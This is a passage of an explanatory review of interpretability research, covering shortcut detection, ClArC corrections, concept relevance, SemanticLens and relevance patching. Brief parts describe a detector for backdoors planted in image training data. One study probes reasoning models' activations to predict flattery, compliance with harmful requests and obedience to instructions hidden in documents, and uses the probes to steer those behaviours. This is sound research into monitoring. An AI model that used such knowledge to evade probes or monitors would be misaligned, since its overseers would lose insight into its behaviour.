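- **A low score proves little.** Anders and colleagues checked 103 categories by hand. Among the 20 with the highest scores, the score was a good guide to which ones contained an artifact. Among the 20 lowest and 63 random ones, it was close to useless, and some of these categories contained artifacts too.
- **The model can use an artifact without forming a visible cluster.** In one experiment they tinted a fifth of the training images of a single handwritten digit. The network trained with tinted 8s often mistook other tinted digits for an 8, but SpRAy gave no sign of it.
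- **The most distinct cluster may be innocent.** For swimming trunks, the two most separate clusters contained perfectly good examples. The third consisted of bare male torsos.

Looking for outliers in a network's hidden activations does not seem to be a substitute for using heatmaps. Anders and colleagues tried one such method, which other researchers had designed to detect backdoors, triggers that an attacker plants in mislabelled training images. It detected a planted backdoor perfectly but did hardly better than chance on a Clever Hans artifact made from the same grey patch. They suggest this is because a backdoor has to outweigh everything else in the picture, whereas a Clever Hans feature appears alongside real evidence for the same answer.

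### Do people notice a shortcut they were not looking for?

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) doubt that explanation methods reveal shortcuts that are not already known. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and deliberately made some of the models depend on a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They tested four attribution methods (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation), a concept-based method called TCAV, and a method that finds influential training images, but they did not test LRP.

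When the researchers knew what to look for, they could use the attribution methods to find the tag and the stripes, but they had trouble finding the blur. The heatmaps also highlighted the tag for models that did not use it.

In one study, 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated how likely they were to recommend a model for use on a scale from 1 to 5. For models with a shortcut, participants who had received no warning gave a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Among participants who had been told about possible shortcuts, only those using TCAV gave a median rating below the midpoint, at 2.

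The result applies only partly to SpRAy. Adebayo and colleagues simulated an unknown shortcut by examining images that did not contain it, and no heatmap can highlight a tag that isn't there. SpRAy analyzes a whole class of training images, so it will include the tagged ones. The horse tag and the blue border show that researchers can find shortcuts nobody suspected. But these successes were picked out afterwards, so they don't show how many shortcuts went unnoticed. The trouble with blur probably carries over to LRP, since a heatmap shows where the relevance is and a blurred background isn't confined to one place.

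Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the information is often present even if people can't see it. For each artifact, they trained 100 models that used it and 100 that did not, then trained a separate classifier to tell from a model's explanations which kind it was. With heatmaps of simple shapes, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on models it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing. This supports analysing heatmaps by machine. However, the classifier learned from 140 models whose faults were already known, and an auditor with one suspect model doesn't have such a set to train on.

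### Removing the shortcut

The simplest fix is to delete the affected images and retrain, but this also discards whatever was useful in them. Anders and colleagues proposed Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), which changes how the network handles the artifact.

Researchers collect images of one class with and without the artifact, record the activations at a hidden layer, and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The classifier's weights, scaled to length one, give a direction v that represents the artifact. This direction is a concept activation vector, as used in TCAV.

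Augmentative ClArC adds the artifact to training examples from all classes and trains the later layers a little longer. The artifact no longer predicts any particular class, so it is less useful to the network for classification.

Projective ClArC needs no retraining. It inserts a step that replaces each activation x by

h(x) = x − v·(vᵀx − vᵀz)

where z is the average activation of clean images. Everything along v moves to the clean average, and everything at right angles to v stays the same.

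This works only if v is accurate. Suppose a layer has two neurons, one that responds to a plaster on the skin and one that responds to the texture of a mole. Clean images average (1, 3), and an image with a plaster gives (7, 3). With the correct direction, v = (1, 0), the correction returns (1, 3). With a slightly wrong direction, v = (0.8, 0.6), it returns (3.16, 0.12). About a third of the excess plaster signal remains, and the mole signal has almost disappeared.

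Skin images were one of the test cases. In the ISIC 2019 collection, colourful plasters appear only beside benign moles, so a network that relies on them could classify a cancer as harmless. When Anders and colleagues added the plaster direction to the activations at one middle layer, the average probability of the true diagnosis fell from 0.97 to 0.30. Projective ClArC raised it back to 0.96, but this result is less impressive than it sounds because the experiment removes the same vector it has just added. Anders and colleagues recognized this problem and also examined unaltered images. At a later layer, relevance moved away from the plasters and towards the moles.

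Gains elsewhere were uneven. On ImageNet, the augmentative version helped a lot with a jigsaw pattern laid over the picture but made almost no difference with the garbage truck watermark. When the jigsaw pattern was added to every test image, an ordinary model's accuracy fell sharply, and correcting the model brought it back up to about 50%. Simple artifacts were easiest to remove in layers near the input, and complicated ones such as mannequin heads in deeper layers.

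There were also clear cases of harm to useful features:

- The pictures of stoles with rounded corners all showed the same person in the same blue stole. At a deeper layer, the correction reduced the relevance of the stole and increased that of the corners.
- A network that classified faces as male or female used shirt collars as a sign of "male". Correcting this also suppressed visible ears, and for some women with collars the relevance of the collar went up. The correction fixed a larger share of the wrong answers than it spoiled of the right ones, but the network had been 94% accurate, so there were many more right answers to spoil and overall accuracy fell.

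Later versions are designed to limit this damage. Pahde and colleagues replaced the classifier's weights with a direction based on how each activation varies with the artifact, cov(a, q)/var(q), where a is the activation and q is 1 if the artifact is present and 0 if not. Like PatternAttribution, this is meant to exclude neurons that carry only noise, which a classifier's weights would include. In 2024, Dreyer and colleagues introduced Right Reason ClArC, which retrains the network with a penalty for sensitivity to the artifact direction.

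*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared the projective and Right Reason versions with three other methods. Two were standard techniques that don't use explanations. Group DRO trains for the worst-performing subgroup, and deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer on a small balanced set. The third, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), alters images just enough to change the model's answer and adds them to the training data. The tests were deliberately hard, with little data and an artifact that almost always accompanied the right answer in both the training and validation images.

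The methods based on explanations generally did better than the other two, and CFKD was the most consistent. Both researchers work in TU Berlin's machine learning group, and Bender is the first author of the CFKD paper, so the comparison is not independent.

Delzer and Bender also found practical problems with the Berlin methods. Every method except CFKD needs to know which images contain the artifact. They tried using SpRAy to supply these labels, but it worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few images broke the pattern. Those exceptions were also too rare in the validation data to choose a method's settings reliably. A hospital with a small, unbalanced collection of scans would face both problems.

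### Models trained without labels

Many classifiers now start from a foundation model, a general-purpose model that has learned to represent images without category labels. If the foundation model relies on a shortcut, every classifier built on it may do the same. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) reports a search for such cases. Researchers at TU Berlin led the study, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025, and Samek was the only author from HHI.

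Kauffmann and colleagues used LRP to explain why a foundation model represents two images as similar, since such a model has no category score to explain. The similarity is a dot product, which multiplies each neuron's values for the two images in the final representation and adds up the products. BiLRP runs LRP on each of these neurons for both images and multiplies the results, which gives a relevance to each pair of features. Suppose a neuron's value is 3 for one X-ray (2 from printed text and 1 from the lungs) and 4 for another (3 from text and 1 from the lungs). The neuron adds 12 to the similarity, of which 6 comes from the text in both images, 1 from the lungs in both, and 5 from text in one image paired with lungs in the other.

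They found this kind of reliance on text in PubMedCLIP, a medical version of the image-and-text model CLIP. The model rated X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar largely because of writing on the images. A COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, but its false positive rate depended on where the negative examples came from. It made no mistakes on those from a large US archive, but wrongly flagged 40% of those from the more varied collection that also supplied the COVID-19 cases, though that was only 10 of 25 images. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* traces this reliance on text to CLIP itself.

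In general-purpose models, the shortcuts differed with the training method. CLIP learns by matching pictures to captions, which rewards attention to text and faces. It linked pictures of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn by matching different crops of the same picture. Both models responded to the people in photographs of people holding fish.

Kauffmann and colleagues also studied anomaly detectors, which learn what normal products look like and flag anything unusual. A simple one, D2Neighbors, measures how far a new image is from the nearest normal ones. Neuralization rewrites this detector, which isn't a neural network, as layers that compute exactly the same score, so that LRP can run through them. LRP assigns most of the relevance to the closest normal images, then divides it among the pixels in proportion to their squared differences from those images.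 If two pixels differ by 3 and 1, they get 90% and 10%.

Much of the relevance fell on real defects, but some fell on the background, where it came mostly from very fine detail. To see whether this mattered, the researchers shrank the photographs with a better method that smooths out such detail. Image quality improved, but the share of defects that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%.

The table shows accuracy in percent for trucks and fish. For product inspection, it shows the F1 score, which accounts for both missed defects and false alarms. In the changed tests, every truck picture had a logo, every fish picture included a person, and the product photographs were shrunk by the better method.

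| Task and model | Original test | Changed test | Changed test after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks, CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 85.0 |
| Trucks, trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | – |
| Fish, SimCLR | 82.2 | 78.6 | – |
| Fish, Barlow Twins | 83.1 | 75.6 | – |
| Fish, trained with labels | 86.2 | 84.2 | – |
| Defects, D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Defects, PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

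The researchers corrected CLIP by removing the channels in an early layer that responded most strongly to text, and corrected the two defect detectors by slightly blurring the input. An earlier paper, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), had found Clever Hans behaviour in every detector it examined and reduced this behaviour by combining several detectors.

Correcting the foundation model saves repeating the work for each classifier built on it. It also applies the same correction to every later use. Text is an artifact when the task is to recognize trucks, but someone who needs CLIP to read road signs would presumably need the channels that respond to text.

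## How does this work relate to mechanistic interpretability?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which components of a network carry out which computation. To stop CLIP from relying on text, for example, researchers had to know which channels inside the network responded to text. A heatmap only shows where in the input the evidence was. Two networks could place all their relevance on a bird's head, one because of its colour and the other because of its shape.

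LRP computes a relevance score for every hidden neuron as it works back from the output to the input. As the Berlin groups moved towards mechanistic interpretability, much of their work went into finding uses for these scores.

### Relevance through one neuron at a time

The first step came from HHI. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023) describes concept relevance propagation (CRP), which restricts LRP's backward pass to chosen neurons. CRP runs LRP down to a hidden layer, sets the relevance of all the other neurons there to zero, and continues to the pixels. This produces a heatmap of one neuron's part in the decision. In image networks, the chosen unit is usually a channel, a group of neurons that apply the same filter, each at a different position.

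The small network from the first section, with inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2 and an output of 5, shows what this adds. Under the basic rule:

| Relevance passes through | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ only | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| h₂ only | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Both (ordinary LRP) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

An ordinary heatmap would leave x₂ blank. The conditional heatmaps show that x₂ supports the output through h₁ and opposes it equally strongly through h₂.

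To learn what a neuron responds to, researchers usually collect the images that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues instead collect the images in which it was most relevant to the model's output, which they call relevance maximization. The two collections may differ because a neuron can be very active and contribute little to the output. Relevance also depends on which output is being studied, so one neuron can have one set of examples for "dog" and another for "cat".

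The researchers applied both techniques to a photograph of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker. The ordinary heatmap highlighted the head, as it did for almost every bird. CRP separated the decision into channels that responded to red spots, black eyes, dots and stripes. The dotted texture on the body was the most relevant feature. The channel for red spots also picked up a red stripe in the tail. The researchers named these concepts based on their own interpretation of the example images.

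CRP can also trace a neuron's relevance to the neurons below it. In one network, a channel for "animal on branch" drew on lower channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. However, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) point out in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* that earlier methods for scoring hidden neurons don't guarantee comparable scores across layers. Their work, led from TU Berlin and BIFOLD, assigns relevance to walks, which are paths that pass through one neuron in each layer, and makes the relevance of all walks add up to one. The relevance of any set of neurons is the sum of the relevance of the walks that pass through it.

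In the small network, the four walks have relevances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and −0.4. The last two pass through h₂, so its relevance is their sum, 0.4. The rules resemble those of probability, but the negative values make some results odd. For example, x₁ contributes 0.8/0.4, or 200%, of h₂'s relevance.

### Neurons with several meanings

All of this is easiest to read when each neuron stands for one thing, and many don't. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. *PURE* (2024), by Maximilian Dreyer, Erblina Purelku and others at HHI, splits such a neuron according to the circuits that feed it, where a circuit is a set of connected components that together perform some function:

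1. Collect the images that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. For each image, use relevance to find which neurons in the layer below were responsible.
3. Cluster the images by these relevance patterns.
4. Treat each cluster as a separate "virtual" neuron with its own inputs.

Suppose a neuron responds to both dogs and cars, and two neurons below it detect fur and metal. Dog pictures might give the fur and metal neurons relevances of about (0.9, 0.1), and car pictures about (0.1, 0.9), which makes two clear clusters. On image networks, PURE separated a neuron's meanings better than clustering by activations did.

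Splitting single neurons doesn't help if a concept is spread over many of them. Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), which Pattarawat Chormai, Montavon, Müller and a colleague published from TU Berlin in 2024, instead searches for groups of directions in activation space, with different groups capturing different concepts. It looks for directions that capture as much relevance as possible, whereas principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, finds those along which activations vary most.

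### Searching a network by text

A large network has too many neurons for a person to inspect the examples for each one. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) uses another model to inspect them instead. For each neuron, SemanticLens takes the images that activate it most and uses CRP to crop away the irrelevant parts. A foundation model such as CLIP turns each crop into a vector, and the average of about 30 of these vectors represents the neuron. SemanticLens selects examples by activation, although HHI researchers had earlier argued for selecting them by relevance.

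Because CLIP places text and images in the same space, a user can type "watermark" and find the neurons whose vectors are closest. The score is the similarity to the typed word minus the similarity to an empty prompt. Each neuron can also be labelled with the best match from a list of concepts, or left unlabelled if no concept on the list is a closer match than the empty prompt. The same vectors can also be used to compare networks. One version of ResNet50, a common image classifier, used a mop-like feature both for mops and for the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat. A version trained for longer had a separate feature for the dog.

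To audit a model with SemanticLens, the user writes one list of valid concepts and another of spurious ones, and the tool checks which list each relevant neuron matches. Dreyer and colleagues ran this audit for the class "ox" in the better-trained ResNet50. Some relevant neurons matched curved horns or short, rough fur, but others matched "palm tree", "cart" and "Indian person".

They then tested the finding with generated pictures that contained these features but no ox. When the fakes contained only one feature, the network's "ox" scores separated real oxen from them almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.98. (AUC is the chance that a random ox picture outscores a random fake.) When the fakes contained all three, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of them. The network did use the shortcut, but no single feature often misled it. They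 also audited 26 more classes and found spurious or background features in every one.

A second audit, of a skin cancer classifier, shows the limits of labelling neurons. Dreyer and colleagues removed the 40 of 512 neurons in one layer that matched artifacts such as rulers, plasters and reddish skin. Adding a red tint to non-melanoma images still lowered the pruned model's accuracy on them by more than 20%, so redness must have been reaching the output through neurons the audit hadn't flagged. Only retraining with artificial artifacts made the network much less sensitive to them.

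The results also depend on the model that supplies the vectors. In a study with more than 218 participants, the automatic measures of how clear or similar concepts are had correlations above 0.74 with human judgements. For similarity, agreement varied with the embedding model and was higher for newer, stronger versions of CLIP. The skin cancer audit needed a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions. CLIP also has its own shortcuts, including the reliance on text that Kauffmann and colleagues found, and these could carry over into the labels.

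Dreyer and colleagues say the method works without human input. Fraunhofer HHI refers instead to "minimal human input" on its *SemanticLens* page, which accompanies the journal version of August 2025. This is more accurate, since someone has to write the lists and inspect the neurons that match neither.

### Relevance patching

Activation patching, a standard experiment in mechanistic interpretability, replaces part of a network's activity and measures the effect. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses LRP to approximate it with little computation. The two first authors are at TU Berlin and BIFOLD, and their co-authors include Neel Nanda, who proposed the earlier approximation they set out to improve.

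Their main test uses sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". A matching prompt swaps the names, so that "John" becomes the right answer. Let L be the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Activation patching runs the model on the original prompt, but overwrites the activation of one component n with its value from the swapped prompt. The effect of that component is

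c(n) = L(original prompt, with n from the swapped prompt) − L(original prompt)

averaged over many pairs. This needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching, Nanda's shortcut, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

c(n) ≈ (n_swapped − n_original) · ∂L/∂n

The gradient ∂L/∂n is reliable only for small changes, and swapping names may change an activation a lot. Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the formula but replaces the gradient with an LRP coefficient ρ, which is the component's relevance per unit of activation.

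A simplified normalization step shows why this can help. Suppose the step computes n/√(n² + 9), and swapping the prompt changes the activation n from 4 to −4. The output goes from 0.8 to −0.8, a change of −1.6. The gradient at n = 4 is 0.072, so attribution patching predicts a change of −8 × 0.072, or about −0.58. LRP treats the denominator, 5, as a constant, so its coefficient is 0.2 and it predicts −8 × 0.2, which is exactly −1.6. The advantage depends on the size of the change. If n fell only to 2, the true change would be about −0.25, and the gradient's estimate of −0.14 would be closer than LRP's −0.40.

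Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested how closely attribution patching and RelP approximate activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts. They looked at the residual stream (the running representation of each token, to which every layer adds), the outputs of the attention layers, and the outputs of the MLPs (the blocks of ordinary neurons between attention layers). The table shows the correlations with activation patching, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

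| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 / 0.993 | 0.961 / 0.982 | 0.671 / 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.507 / 0.967 | 0.981 / 0.986 | 0.728 / 0.898 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.501 / 0.948 | 0.879 / 0.903 | 0.695 / 0.874 |
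| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.717 / 0.981 | 0.933 / 0.965 | 0.684 / 0.922 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |

The most striking result is the rise from 0.006 to 0.956 for GPT-2 Large. The gains for attention outputs were mostly small because attribution patching already did well there, and on GPT-2 Small attribution patching did slightly better than RelP. The researchers used no special rule for attention, so for the GPT-2 and Pythia models, RelP differs from attribution patching only in treating the normalization factor and the non-linear part of the activation function as constants.

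RelP was weakest on Qwen2 7B, the largest model tested, where no correlation exceeded 0.622. This is a reason for caution about using RelP on larger models, though a result from one model isn't enough to tell whether size was the cause.

A high correlation means that RelP scores components much as activation patching would on this task, but it doesn't explain how the model picks the right name. When Kevin Wang and colleagues mapped the circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small in 2022, they also had to study what individual attention heads attended to and copied before they could describe an algorithm.

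### Pruning, attention heads and reasoning models

Researchers can also test relevance scores inside a network by deleting the parts that score low. *Attribution-guided Pruning* (2025), by Sayed Mohammad Vakilzadeh Hatefi and others at HHI, scores the individual weights of language models by their relevance on a set of reference texts and removes the lowest-scoring ones. Using general texts compresses the model, while using examples of one task, such as the name-swapping task, leaves weights that form a candidate circuit. The researchers also used the scores to guide a repair, removing components that were relevant to toxic outputs but mattered little for ordinary text.

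If a pruned model still performs the task, the remaining weights are sufficient for it. That is stronger evidence than a relevance score alone, but another set of weights might also have been sufficient.

HHI's recent work has shifted heavily towards language models. Four of the five main-conference ICLR 2026 papers on Samek's HHI publication list concern them. In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (2025), Patrick Kahardipraja and others at HHI used relevance to classify attention heads in models that answer questions about a supplied passage. Some heads process the instructions and retrieve information from the passage, while others store facts learned in training. They then altered the heads' attention weights and showed that this influenced the answers, so relevance isn't the only evidence for the classification.

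Some of the newest work doesn't use LRP. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could use a model's activations to predict what it would do before this was clear from its text. They studied four open models that write out their reasoning before answering, and six behaviours, including flattering the user, complying with harmful requests and following instructions hidden in a document.

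To find out where a decision happens, they cut each response after every sentence and let the model finish it ten times. The share of endings that show the behaviour gives its probability at that point. Small differences in wording affected this probability. In one case, the model had a 70% chance of complying with the request after beginning its response with "Okay, so I need to", but a 40% chance after "Alright, so I need to".

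They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to predict these probabilities. Depending on the model and behaviour, the probe was right 64% to 91% of the time about whether the behaviour was more likely than not. A probe trained only on final answers, where the behaviour had already appeared, was much worse at predicting it early in the reasoning. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models represent future behaviour differently from behaviour already in the text.

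This work is relevant to steering, which means changing a model's behaviour while it runs. The usual method adds a vector, typically derived from finished answers, to the model's activations. Kortukov and colleagues instead generate several candidates for each sentence and keep the one with the highest or lowest probe score. In an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, this changed the share of answers in which the model chose a quick reward over a larger later one from 46.2% to 5.1% or 88.9%, depending on the direction of steering.

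For that model, adding vectors made the text less natural, by a standard measure, in 9 of 12 settings, while choosing sentences did so in only 1. But when the researchers used the new method to steer OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b towards seeking wealth, 18% of its answers broke the required format. Adding vectors also had a stronger effect in three of the six tests on that model, and generating several candidates for every sentence takes a lot of compute.

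The probe results show that the activations contain information about what comes next, but not that the model uses this information to decide. Choosing sentences would work with any accurate predictor, even one that had no part in the model's computation. The researchers' suggestion that these features capture the model's intentions therefore goes further than their experiments support.

### What relevance, sparse autoencoders and interventions each establish

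Relevance propagation divides up an output the network has already produced, while an intervention changes the computation and measures the new output. In the small network, removing x₁ lowers the output by 3 and removing x₂ changes nothing. A rule that conserves relevance can't match both effects, because its scores must add up to the output of 5 and the effects add up to only 3.

Interventions give more direct evidence of cause, but each one has a narrow scope. Patching measures only the effect of swapping one component between two particular prompts. Like leave-one-out, it can also miss redundant components, because if two attention heads do the same thing, patching only one of them may change very little.

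Sparse autoencoders address the different problem of what the components should be. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally each feature has one meaning, as PURE's virtual neurons are supposed to. Researchers still need relevance or interventions to find out which features the model used for a given answer.

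Rezaei Jafari and colleagues combined all three on the small Pythia 70M model, in a test of whether verbs agree with their subjects. They took features from existing autoencoders, ranked them with RelP, and kept only the highest-ranked ones active, with everything else fixed at its average value. If L is the model's preference for the correct verb, a circuit's faithfulness is

(L(circuit) − L(nothing active)) / (L(full model) − L(nothing active))

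About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas roughly 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. RelP found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, which took ten steps per calculation. But the autoencoders don't reproduce the activations perfectly, and performance collapsed when the researchers also removed the leftover error in the residual stream. The dictionary was therefore missing some of what the model needed. The method also requires matched pairs of prompts and a single word to score, so it can't be used on most of the free-form text that people use language models to write.
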